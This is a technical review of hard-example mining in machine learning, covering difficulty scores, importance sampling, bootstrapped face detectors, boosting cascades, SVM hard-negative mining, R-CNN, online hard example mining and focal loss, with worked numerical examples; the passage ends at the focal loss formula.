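# Hard-example mining in deep learning: selecting and generating difficult training examples, and what they do for generalisation

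## What makes a training example hard, and what it could mean for hard examples to help

Hard-example mining methods in machine learning concentrate training on the examples a model currently gets wrong or nearly wrong. The approach dates from the mid-1990s at the latest, when researchers training face detectors collected their programs' false alarms and trained on them. Later methods choose batches for image classifiers, near-miss passages for text search and problems for language models. Some recent ones generate new hard examples instead of looking for them.

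An example is hard if the current model has high loss or low confidence on it, or gets it wrong. Hardness therefore depends on both the example and the current state of the model, so an image can be hard in the first hour of training and easy in the third.

### Loss, gradients and the examples that stop mattering

A classifier turns an input into one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training usually compares these probabilities with the recorded label using the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the recorded class y. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 and a probability of 0.03 gives a loss of 3.5. The aim of training is to make the average loss over all N examples small.

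Computing that average over a million images before every adjustment would be too slow, so practitioners use mini-batch gradient descent. They draw a small random batch, compute the gradient on it (the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest), and move the parameters a short step the opposite way. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the highest-scoring class changes, and generalisation is how well the model performs on inputs that were not in the training set.

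Most examples soon contribute little to this process. For softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient at the model's output is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, so it is close to zero once p_y, the predicted probability of the recorded class, reaches 0.98. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, showed that the gradient over all the parameters is never larger than a constant times the gradient at the output, so an example with a tiny output error can barely move any weight in the network. They also observed that a network handles many examples properly after a few epochs, and that training could ignore most of those without harming the final model.

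Class imbalance, a large difference in the number of examples per class, makes the problem worse. In object detection, nearly every region of an image is background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the ratio at up to 100,000 background examples per object for detectors that slide a window across the image, and at around 70 to 1 for those that first propose candidate boxes. With so many background examples, even negligible losses can add up to far more than the loss on a hard object. If a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each of 100,000 background windows, their losses sum to about 1,000, against 2.3 for one object whose correct class it gives a probability of only 0.1.

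### Four ways to have a high loss

A training example may be hard because it lies near the decision boundary, like a husky that looks much like a wolf. It may be rare, with too few similar examples in the training set for the model to learn the pattern. Its label may be wrong. It may also be ambiguous, like an image that even experts would disagree about how to label, or it may not belong in the dataset at all.

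Different kinds of hard example call for different, sometimes opposite, treatment. More training on examples near a class boundary sharpens the boundary, and rare examples are a reason to collect more like them, but wrong labels need correcting or deleting. Ambiguous examples limit how far the loss can fall. If annotators split evenly between two classes on identical images, the best available prediction is 0.5 for each, and the average cross-entropy loss on those images can't go below 0.69 however long training lasts. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes rare examples from out-of-place ones by probability. The process that produces the data has a small chance of generating a rare example, but no chance of generating an out-of-place one, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits.

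The loss alone doesn't show why an example is hard, since a p_y of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 in all four cases. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested this by making examples hard in different ways in a dataset of 200 image classes. They made classes rarer by halving the number of images at each of four steps. They also shifted the pixels of images towards the decision boundary of a strong pre-trained classifier, keeping only images that it still classified correctly, and replaced labels at random with a probability of up to 40%. Average loss rose and confidence fell in every case, though less steeply for the boundary images. The same happened when they made some classes more varied than others.

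Information beyond the loss helps distinguish mislabelled examples from hard ones. Forouzesh and Thiran found that the distance between an example's internal representation and the average for its labelled class, taken halfway through training, rose with wrong labels but stayed flat with hardness. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, objected on similar grounds to measuring difficulty with a single number. They measured how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles, once with the example in the training set and once with it held out. They used these measurements to identify three kinds of extreme difficulty: examples that look mislabelled, examples that are easy only when the label is given, and examples that are ambiguous either way.

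Wrong labels are common, even in well-established benchmarks. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) gives typical error rates of at least 5% for these datasets. If the mislabelled examples all have high loss, they could make up half of the hardest tenth of such a dataset, which is the part that hard-example mining would select.

### Measuring difficulty

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, noted that learning difficulty has no agreed formal definition. Researchers measure it with a handful of scores. The table applies four of them to three invented skin images, all labelled "nevus" (a benign mole). The classifier's probabilities for nevus, melanoma and other are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for image A; 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for image B; and 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02 for image C.

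| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log p_y | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.51 |
| Gradient norm at the output | ‖p − y‖, with y as the 0/1 label vector | 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| Margin | score of the recorded class minus the highest other score | 4.58 | −0.11 | −3.46 |
| Predictive entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k over all classes k | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

A low margin indicates a hard example, as does a high loss, gradient norm or entropy. Loss, gradient norm and margin all rank C hardest. Entropy ranks B hardest because it measures only how spread out the prediction is and ignores the label. C could be a melanoma mislabelled as a nevus or a very unusual nevus, and nothing in its column shows which.

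An example's difficulty depends on how much its margin varies between training runs, as well as on its mean margin. *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, shows that for normally distributed margins and an exponential loss, the expected loss is exp(−μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean margin and σ² its variance. An example with a mean margin of 2 and a variance of 4 therefore has the same expected loss as one that sits exactly on the boundary in every run.

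Many researchers track scores over the whole of training because a single epoch is a noisy snapshot. Tracking alone does not separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) plotted the entropy of a nevus wrongly recorded as melanoma beside that of a difficult but correctly labelled nevus, and found that the two curves nearly coincide. They therefore gave the entropy a positive sign when the prediction agrees with the label and a negative sign when it does not, then summed it over the epochs. On average, hard but correctly labelled examples start out negative and turn positive, while mislabelled ones stay negative.

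Seedat and colleagues ran the widest comparison, introducing eight types of hardness into datasets and testing how well 13 scoring methods found them in more than 14,000 set-ups. Scores that follow the model's confidence during training did best overall. Randomly assigned wrong labels were generally easier to find than plausible ones, such as a car labelled as a truck, and the methods tended to perform worse as the share of hard examples grew. The scores rank examples, but they stress that the scores cannot show which type of hardness a dataset contains. Combining scores does not solve this problem. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several into one composite for robustness, but the composite still groups mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical examples together.

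### Selecting, reweighting and generating

A difficulty score can be used in three ways. Selection, or mining, means choosing which existing examples to train on. Online hard example mining, for instance, keeps only the highest-loss candidate boxes in each image. Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a factor that depends on difficulty. Generation makes new examples intended to be hard. Selection can save computation, which reweighting cannot, but both are limited to examples already in the dataset. Generation avoids that limit, but a new example may no longer match its label, so someone has to check that it does.

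Reweighting can give hard examples more weight or less. Focal loss, which is popular for object detectors, multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ, where the user sets γ. To train models that are better at exposing label errors, Pellegrino and colleagues studied a loss that multiplies cross-entropy by p_y^γ instead. With γ = 2 and p_y = 0.1, focal loss gives the example a weight of 0.81 and the other loss gives it a weight of 0.01. Focal loss makes sense if the low probability is a sign that the model still has something to learn from the example, and the other loss makes sense if it is a sign of a bad label.

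Selection also changes the objective that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises L = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Suppose each step instead draws example i with probability q_i and follows its gradient ∇ℓ_i. The average step is then Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i, the gradient of Σ q_i ℓ_i, in which example i counts N q_i times as much as it does in L. The two objectives are the same if every q_i = 1/N. For other probabilities, multiplying each sampled gradient by 1/(N q_i) cancels q_i and restores the average step to (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ_i.

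A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss on each point is half its squared distance from θ. Uniform sampling leads to θ = 1, the mean. If we instead draw the 4 half of the time and each 0 one time in six, training without correction settles at θ = 2. The correction multiplies each gradient from a 0 by 1/(4 × 1/6) = 1.5 and each gradient from the 4 by 1/(4 × 1/2) = 0.5, which brings training back to θ = 1.

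Moving to θ = 2 raises the average loss from 1.5 to 2 but cuts the largest single loss from 4.5 to 2. The change is worthwhile if the 4 represents a rare kind of case that will matter later, but if it is a typo for 0.4, the change fits the model to an error.

With the correction, the only purpose of uneven sampling is to reduce the random variation between steps. At θ = 1 the four gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −3, with a variance of 3 under uniform sampling. Corrected uneven sampling produces only the values 1.5 and −1.5, which have the same mean and a variance of 2.25. No other choice of q gives a lower variance, since *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014) proves that the variance is smallest when q_i is proportional to the size of example i's gradient. Computing every gradient first would defeat the purpose, so *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*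 (2017) uses the loss as a stand-in. Katharopoulos and Fleuret later replaced the loss with their bound from the output layer, which tracks the gradient more closely with little extra computation.

This division is less clear for large networks. A network that can fit every training example drives all the losses towards zero whatever their weights, so the weights mostly affect the path of training and which of many good fits it reaches. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their theory that extra weight on hard examples may speed up convergence, but that good generalisation also requires keeping the reweighted training data close to the test data.

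### Three kinds of benefit

When a paper reports that hard examples helped, it may mean that the model reached the same accuracy sooner, that it ended with higher accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy), or that it did better on data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution accuracy). Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, belongs with out-of-distribution accuracy because both can change in the opposite direction from average accuracy.

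Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, compared several sampling methods for training a standard image network on Clothing-1M, a collection of about a million clothing photographs with labels scraped from the web. Corrected sampling by gradient size reached 69% accuracy in 9 epochs and uniform sampling took 30, but both finished at 70%, so the gain was only in speed. Choosing the examples with the largest gradients, without correction, never reached 69%. Epoch counts also somewhat overstate the benefit of selection because they leave out the scoring. They estimate that scoring ten candidates for each one trained on takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself, although extra machines can do the scoring in parallel.

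Training on selected examples can lower in-distribution accuracy while raising out-of-distribution accuracy, so testing only one can mislead. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense, using only the third of the examples on which the model's confidence in the right answer had fluctuated most. Accuracy on WinoGrande's own validation questions was 78.7%, against 79.7% with all the data. On a separately collected test of the same skill, it was 87.6%, against 86.0%. The effect on subgroups is even harder to predict. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their own method might favour rare groups, because models learn the majority faster, or neglect them, because rare groups count for little in the average loss the method is designed to reduce.

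Lower training loss is not evidence of better accuracy on either kind of test data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks trained on images with completely random labels reached zero training error but did no better than chance on test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares this result with training the same networks on the true labels, where training error is similarly low but test error is low too. Methods that pick examples by loss or gradient size aim directly at reducing training loss, so a fall in it mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

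A large fall in training loss may bring only a small fall in test error. In Katharopoulos and Fleuret's experiments, corrected sampling cut training loss by up to a factor of ten for the same computing time, but cut test error by a relative 5% to 17%. Even this smaller gain might come only from faster training, since a faster method gets further in a fixed time.

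## 1994 to 2014: collecting false alarms, from face detectors to selective search

Face detectors of the 1990s used a sliding window. They classified the small square at every position in an image as face or non-face, then shrank the image and repeated the process so that the same square would cover larger faces. A window of 20 by 20 pixels fits into a 320-by-240 image at 301 × 221 = 66,521 positions before any shrinking. In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1996) tested their system on images that held 507 faces and 83,099,211 windows, or about 164,000 windows per face. A classifier that wrongly accepted one background window in a thousand would have raised about 164 false alarms for every face.

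The same imbalance makes it difficult to choose training data. Faces are easy to collect from mugshot databases, and their numbers stay manageable. But any window without a face is a non-face example, so a few photographs supply millions of them. Most are patches of sky or wall that a partly trained classifier already rejects. The useful ones are the hard negatives, background windows that the classifier mistakes for faces.

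### Bootstrapping

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, used the detector's own mistakes to find them. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy, a name that has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a dataset at random. It has four steps:

1. Start with all the faces and a small set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on them.
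3. Run the detector on other images and collect the non-face windows that it classifies as faces.
4. Add these windows to the training set as non-faces and return to step 2.

If the images in step 3 contain no faces, every detection is an error, so none of the hard examples can be mislabelled.

Sung and Poggio's classifier measured the distance from each 19-by-19 window to 12 prototype patterns, six summarising faces and six summarising the non-faces that looked most like faces. A small neural network then used the distances to classify the window. The final training set had 4,150 faces, some of them mirrored or slightly rotated copies, and 43,166 non-faces. On 301 mugshots the system found 96.3% of the faces with 3 false alarms. When Sung and Poggio replaced the non-face prototypes with six more face prototypes, it found 85.3% with 21 false alarms, so the face-like non-faces were useful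 as reference points as well as training examples.

Those numbers don't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, but *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection* (Sung, 1996) does, by comparing two detectors trained on the same 4,150 faces. One was also trained on over 40,000 non-faces gathered in two bootstrap cycles, about 6,000 of them in the second. The other was trained on 40,000 non-faces chosen at random. On 23 cluttered images containing 147 faces, the bootstrapped detector raised 13 false alarms and the other raised 44.

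The bootstrapped detector also missed more faces, 23 against 15. Sung still counts the result as a gain because total errors fell from 59 to 36, and attributes the extra misses to adding better non-faces while leaving the faces unchanged. Hard negatives push the decision boundary towards the faces, much as a stricter threshold would. Sung reports each detector at a single setting, so it's unclear how much of the improvement a stricter threshold on the other detector would have matched. However, Sung let the other detector use the non-face prototypes that bootstrapping had found, which probably narrowed the gap. Both training sets were about the same size, so any gain from bootstrapping here was in accuracy, not speed.

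Sung also offered a theoretical reason for the method. Ideally a learner would pick the example that most reduces its expected error over all inputs, but finding that example takes too much computation for most models. Picking the examples where the model is most uncertain needs less computation. Bootstrapping replaces uncertainty with the actual error, which can be measured because the labels are already known. Sung warned that error and uncertainty may not always correspond.

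Rowley and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that worked directly on pixels. They began with 1,000 images of random noise as the non-faces. In each round, they ran the network on photographs of scenery without faces, added as many as 250 false detections to the training set, and continued training from the previous weights. The 120 scenery photographs contained 146,212,178 windows, and a typical run selected about 8,000 of them, or one in 18,000.

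Networks that started from different random weights collected different negatives, so Rowley and colleagues hoped they would make different mistakes. One network found 92.7% of the test faces with 1,768 false alarms, and another found 91.9% with 1,546. Accepting only the detections on which both agreed left 87.0% of the faces and 209 false alarms. If the errors had been independent, the expected number of shared false alarms would have been well below one, so some background windows evidently fool networks however they were trained.

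A later meta-analysis of neurally inspired face detectors ran 16 experiments on the techniques behind several successful systems, including this one. It found that bootstrapping and the boosting method AdaBoost consistently gave significant improvements.

### Boosting and the cascade

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by training each on examples that the earlier ones found difficult. Sung describes an early version from work on character recognition that used three networks. The first trains on ordinary data. The second trains on a set in which half the examples are ones the first got wrong, and the third trains only on examples where the first two disagree. The final output is the majority vote of the three. If each network has error rate ε and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, so an error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%. The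 method needs a lot of data, because the second and third networks require new examples that the earlier ones got wrong or disagreed on.

AdaBoost avoids that by keeping every example and changing its weight. Suppose ten examples each have weight 0.1 and the first weak classifier gets two of them wrong, for a weighted error of ε = 0.2. AdaBoost gives this classifier a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) = 0.69, multiplies the weights of its mistakes by e^α = 2 and those of its successes by e^−α = 0.5, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The two mistakes now weigh 0.25 each and the eight successes 0.0625 each. Since the mistakes hold half the total weight, the same classifier would now do no better than a coin toss, and the next one has to be different. A mislabelled example also gains weight each time a weak classifier disagrees with its label.

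Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost in their 2001 face detector. Each weak classifier compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. They arranged the boosted classifiers in a cascade, where a window must pass each stage to reach the next. The first stage used only two rectangle features, but it kept over 99% of faces and rejected about 60% of non-faces. Later stages used more features but ran on far fewer windows. If 20 stages each pass 99.9% of faces and 50% of non-faces, and their errors are independent, the cascade keeps 98% of faces and about one non-face in a million.

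The cascade also builds bootstrapping into the detector, because each new stage trains on the non-faces that all the earlier stages wrongly accepted. Each level of difficulty gets its own stage, whereas Sung and Poggio retrained a single classifier on a growing set. Usable negatives quickly become rare as stages are added. If each stage passes half the non-faces, only about one background window in 1,000 gets through ten stages, so finding 5,000 negatives means scanning about 5 million windows. After 20 stages, it means scanning about 5 billion.

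### The mining algorithm for support vector machines

Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector returned to a single classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM). It described each window by histograms of edge directions in small cells, and scored the window by a weighted sum of these numbers, with learned weights. Dalal and Triggs also retrained the detector on false alarms. The design won the 2006 detection challenge of PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs.

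Bootstrapping was a heuristic until 2010, when Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues proved in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that, for SVMs, a version of it produces exactly the same model as training on the entire dataset.

Write x for an example's features, y for its label (+1 for an object and −1 for background) and β for the weights, so that the score is β·x. Training an SVM minimises

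L(β) = ½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i β·x_i).

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much the errors count against it. The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero once y β·x reaches 1, meaning the example is on the correct side of the boundary with some margin. At the minimum, β is a weighted sum of only the examples with y β·x ≤ 1, called the support vectors. Deleting all the other examples and retraining would produce the same β.

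Felzenszwalb and colleagues therefore call an example hard if y β·x < 1 and easy if y β·x > 1. Sung and Poggio collected only outright false alarms, but under this definition a background window can be hard even though the model classifies it correctly. The algorithm keeps a cache, a working subset small enough for memory:

1. Train the SVM to its optimum on the cache.
2. Look for hard examples in the full dataset. If the cache already contains all of them, stop.
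3. Remove any number of easy examples from the cache.
4. Add new examples, including at least one hard one that the cache lacked, and return to step 1.

In a made-up problem with one feature and one weight, the only object is at 2, the background examples are at −4, −3, −1 and −0.5, and C is 10. The cache starts with 2 and −4.

| Round | Cache | Trained weight | Lowest value of L on the cache | Hard examples missing from the cache |
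|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1, −0.5 |
| 2 | 2, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2, −1, −0.5 | 2 | 2 | none |

After round 1 the example at −4 has a score of −2, so it is easy and the algorithm drops it from the cache. The example at −1 has a score of −0.5, which is on the correct side but inside the margin, so the algorithm adds it. In round 3 every example satisfies y β·x ≥ 1 and the search ends. Only the example at −0.5 determines the final weight, and the example at −3 never entered the cache.

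When the algorithm stops, its β is optimal for the full dataset. This β minimises L on the cache, and every example outside the cache has zero loss, so L has the same value on the cache as on the full dataset. For any other β, L on the cache is at most L on the full dataset, because it leaves out terms that are never negative. So no other β can have a lower L on the full dataset.

The algorithm must also stop. Removing easy examples doesn't change the lowest value of L on the cache, since their loss is zero at the current β and at every β close to it. Adding a hard example raises L at the current β, which was the only minimum, so the lowest value rises in every round, as in the fourth column of the table. No cache can therefore occur twice, and a finite dataset has only finitely many subsets.

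Unlike most methods that select examples by loss, the algorithm leaves the training objective unchanged, because the examples it omits have a loss of exactly zero. It saves memory and time, since most steps of stochastic gradient descent over every window would fall on easy windows and only shrink the weights slightly.

The removal step in the proof requires L to be convex, or bowl-shaped. An easy example has zero loss near the current β but may have a large loss further away. This doesn't matter when L is convex, because a point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is then lowest everywhere. The loss of a deep network has many separate minima, and removing easy examples could create a lower one in a distant region where the network gets those examples wrong. Step 1 also fails, because no known procedure guarantees finding the lowest point of such a loss. Cross-entropy adds a smaller problem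 because it never reaches exactly zero, so removing even a very easy example changes the objective a little. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the version of mining used for neural networks and boosted trees has no convergence proof, and that researchers usually run it only once.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues' own detector only partly met the conditions. It had a coarse filter for the whole object and finer filters for parts, which could shift to fit a person's pose or a bicycle's angle. The training images recorded a box around each object but not where its parts were, so the score was the maximum over all placements of the parts. With this score, the loss is convex for background examples but not for objects. They therefore fixed the placements in the objects, solved the resulting convex problem by mining, updated the placements and repeated these steps. Each repetition lowers the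 loss or leaves it unchanged, but the process reaches only a local optimum and depends on a good starting model. They also ran the mining for a fixed number of rounds, with a memory limit on the cache, so even the convex part may not have reached its guaranteed solution.

### Selective search

A detector can also avoid scoring most background windows. Selective search, which Jasper Uijlings and colleagues published in 2013, proposes a limited set of boxes that might contain an object of any class. It first over-segments the image, splitting it into many small regions of similar pixels, more than there are objects. It then merges the two most similar neighbouring regions, recomputes the similarities and repeats until one region covers the whole image. The box around every region that existed at any stage becomes a candidate, so *n* starting regions give up to 2*n* − 1 boxes.

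The similarity of two regions is the sum of up to four terms, each between 0 and 1. The colour and texture terms measure how much the regions' histograms overlap. The size term is 1 − (a + b)/s, where a and b are the areas of the regions and s is the area of the image. It makes small regions merge early and keeps one region from absorbing its neighbours one by one. The fill term is 1 − (B − a − b)/s, where B is the area of the box around both regions, and it favours regions that fit into each other. For regions of 1,000 and 500 pixels in a 10,000-pixel image, with a joint box of 1,800 pixels, size is 0.85 and fill is 0.97. Repeating the procedure with other colour spaces and starting segmentations gives more varied boxes, usually about 2,000 per image.

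Selective search proposes the same boxes whether the classifier is untrained or nearly perfect, so it is not hard-example mining. It removes background that doesn't look like any object, which is mostly easy. The 2,000 boxes that remain are probably harder on average than random windows, but selective search doesn't identify which ones a particular model gets wrong. It can also lose objects permanently. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, found that its boxes covered about 98% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, but only 91.6% of those in the ImageNet detection dataset, which has 200 classes.

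### R-CNN: proposals, network features and hard negatives

Girshick and colleagues combined these pieces in R-CNN. For each image, selective search proposes about 2,000 boxes. R-CNN stretches each one to 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through a convolutional network, which outputs 4,096 features. A separate linear SVM for each class then uses these features to score the box.

The network first learns to classify whole images from ImageNet, then continues training on proposals, with 32 object boxes and 96 background boxes drawn at random for each batch of 128. This over-represents objects but doesn't select for difficulty. Only the last stage, which trains the SVMs, uses hard negatives. Mining is necessary there because the features don't fit in memory. With 2,400 boxes for each of 5,000 images and 4,096 four-byte numbers per box, they take up nearly 200 gigabytes. The standard mining method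 for SVMs converged quickly, and accuracy stopped rising after a single pass over the images.

The SVMs' accuracy depended heavily on which boxes counted as negatives. A box that covers half of a car is neither a good example of a car nor clearly background. Girshick and colleagues measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To train the SVMs, they used only the hand-drawn boxes as objects, treated proposals with an IoU below 0.3 as background, and left out the rest. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, which averages over classes and runs from 0 to 100. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered mAP by 5 points, and setting it to 0 lowered mAP by 4.

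Mining probably makes the choice of overlap threshold matter more. With a threshold of 0.5, boxes that contain much of an object become negatives, and mining selects them first because they also score highly. With a threshold of 0, the SVM gets no negatives that show part of an object, so it doesn't learn to reject a box around a car's bonnet.

Incomplete labels cause a similar problem. In the main training images of the ImageNet detection dataset, annotators had not marked every object, so an apparent false alarm might be a real dog that nobody had labelled. Girshick and colleagues therefore took negatives only from a smaller, fully annotated set. Mining 5,000 of those images, about half, instead of the whole set lowered mAP by 0.5 points and halved the SVMs' training time.

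Girshick and colleagues came closest to measuring what hard negatives contributed when they compared the SVMs with the network's own softmax output. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the SVMs reached 54.2% mAP and the softmax 50.9%. They had trained the softmax on random negatives rather than hard ones, but also with a looser definition of an object, any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, which puts less emphasis on precise position. They thought both differences probably played a part. Hard negatives may therefore account for some of the 3.3 points, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

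Better features brought a much larger gain. Uijlings and colleagues' detector used the same kind of boxes as R-CNN and also mined hard negatives, but it used hand-designed features and scored 35.1% on PASCAL VOC 2010. R-CNN scored 50.2%, before a final step that adjusts the boxes. Girshick and colleagues guessed that some changes to the network's training could close the remaining gap between the softmax and the SVMs. R-CNN's successor, Fast R-CNN, did so in 2015 and dropped the SVMs and their separate mining stage.

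## 2015 to 2021: online hard example mining, focal loss and detectors that use neither

Fast R-CNN runs its convolutional layers once per image instead of once per candidate box. These layers produce a feature map, a grid of numbers with a lower resolution than the image. For each box from selective search, RoI pooling takes the matching patch of the map and reduces it to a fixed-length vector. A few more layers use this vector to predict a probability for each class and for background, and a correction to the box's position. A single training run adjusts all these layers together.

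That left no obvious place for hard-negative mining. Bootstrapping freezes the model while it scans for hard examples, and for R-CNN's SVMs each scan covered tens or hundreds of images. Deep detectors train over hundreds of thousands of small steps, and Shrivastava and colleagues point out that freezing the model for even a few steps at a time would slow training dramatically. Mining was also easier in R-CNN because its features were already fixed. Every training step in Fast R-CNN changes the features, so stored hard examples start to go out of date as soon as training resumes.

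Fast R-CNN chose its regions by fixed rules instead. Each training step used 64 regions from each of two images. A region counted as an object if its IoU with a labelled box was at least 0.5, and as background if its highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. Regions were drawn at random within each group, with three background regions for every object region. The lower limit of 0.1 was a crude substitute for mining, based on the assumption that a box containing part of an object, such as a horse's leg, is more confusing than a box of empty sky.

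Shrivastava and colleagues tested both rules on PASCAL VOC 2007. Removing the one-to-three ratio, or raising it, cut mAP by about 3 points. Removing the overlap limit lowered a smaller network's mAP from 59.6 to 57.2 but slightly raised that of the larger VGG16 network, from 67.2 to 67.5. The limit also excludes any confusing background that touches no object, such as a scarecrow alone in a field.

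### Online hard example mining

Online hard example mining (OHEM) freezes the model for only one mini-batch. Each image already supplies about 2,000 candidate regions, so the method can find hard ones without searching other images. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the convolutional layers on two images to get their feature maps.
2. Pass all of the roughly 4,000 regions through the later layers and compute the loss of each.
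3. Sort the regions by loss. Keep the one with the highest loss, delete every other region whose IoU with it is above 0.7, and repeat with the next region left.
4. Compute gradients for the 128 hardest of the remaining regions and update the network.

Step 2 repeats only the later layers because the regions of an image share a feature map. Step 3 keeps near-copies out of the batch. If the network mistakes a dog's head for a cat, dozens of overlapping boxes around the head have almost the same high loss. Some of them pool the same features, since the map is coarser than the image. Training on all of them would count one mistake many times.

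OHEM needs neither of Fast R-CNN's rules. If the batches had too few regions from one class, the loss on that class would rise until its regions were among the hardest, which OHEM selects. OHEM can take only background regions from an image with a car in plain view, or only object regions from an image whose background is plain sky.

The method raised accuracy on every benchmark that Shrivastava and colleagues tried. The newest, COCO, is a larger collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. Its AP averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so scores are much lower than on PASCAL VOC.

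| Training images | Test images | Fast R-CNN | With OHEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| VOC 2007 and 2012 | VOC 2007 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| VOC 2012 | VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| COCO | COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

Only the first row compares two detectors that they trained themselves on the same schedule. The other baselines are published Fast R-CNN scores, so differences in training may account for part of those gains. The improvement was also uneven across classes. On VOC 2007, scores for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5 and for television monitors from 68.1 to 75.9, but the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2.

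Online hard example mining (OHEM) improves in-distribution accuracy but slows training. With VGG16, it lengthened each step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds, so the 80,000 steps on VOC 2007 would take about 22 hours instead of 13. It also used 2.3 gigabytes more memory. Both detectors ran for the same number of steps, so OHEM used much more computation, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from choosing hard examples.

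Easy regions have small gradients, so training on every region might concentrate on the hard ones automatically. To test this, Shrivastava and colleagues raised the batch from 128 regions to 2,048, about half of those in two images, and tripled the learning rate. VGG16 then reached 68.7 on VOC 2007. This was 1.5 of the 2.7 points gained with online hard example mining, achieved without selecting regions by loss.

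In their other set-ups, the large batch accounted for a smaller share of the gain, about a third, and selection accounted for the rest. With one image per step, where a batch of 2,048 regions includes nearly all of the image's regions, ordinary sampling scored 66.3, the large batch 67.5 and mining 69.7. With two images per step, the smaller network scored 59.6, 60.4 and 62.0, in the same order.

OHEM also gave the lowest training loss. To compare the methods fairly, Shrivastava and colleagues measured the average loss every 20,000 steps over all regions in the training images, including easy ones. OHEM's lower loss suggests better optimisation, even though it does not directly minimise this average because it ignores most regions at each step. Lower training loss did not always mean higher accuracy, though. VGG16 trained without the 0.1 overlap limit had the highest training loss but a slightly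 higher mAP than VGG16 trained with it.

### Focal loss

Fast R-CNN's successor, Faster R-CNN, replaced selective search with a small network that scores anchor boxes, predefined boxes of several sizes and shapes centred on each position of the feature map. This proposal stage leaves one or two thousand candidates for the main classifier. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO skip this stage and classify every anchor box directly. They were simpler and faster, but their AP was 10% to 40% lower in relative terms.

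Detectors without a proposal stage face an extreme imbalance between objects and background. A typical one-stage detector classifies about 100,000 anchor boxes per image, and only around 100 of them overlap an object enough to count as positive. On COCO, each anchor box also has a separate yes-or-no output for each of the 80 classes, so there are about 80,000 negative outputs for each positive one. SSD kept only the background boxes with the highest loss for training, at most three for each box matched to an object. YOLO used every box but halved the loss on background boxes.

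In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), Lin, Goyal and colleagues argued that this imbalance was the main reason one-stage detectors were less accurate. If p is the predicted probability that a box contains an object of a given class, then the probability of the correct answer, p_t, is p for an object and 1 − p for background, and cross-entropy is −log p_t. In a batch with 100,000 easy background boxes at p_t = 0.99 and 100 hard examples at p_t = 0.1, more than four fifths of the loss comes from the easy boxes.

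A common remedy is to multiply the loss of objects by a constant α and that of background by 1 − α. This balances the two classes, but it treats an easy background box and a hard one alike. Reducing the loss from blank sky would reduce the loss from the scarecrow by the same factor. A better weight depends on p_t. It should be close to 1 when p_t is small and shrink to 0 as p_t approaches 1. Lin and colleagues chose (1 − p_t)^γ, which gives the focal loss:

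FL(p_t) = −α_t (1 − p_t)^γ log p_t

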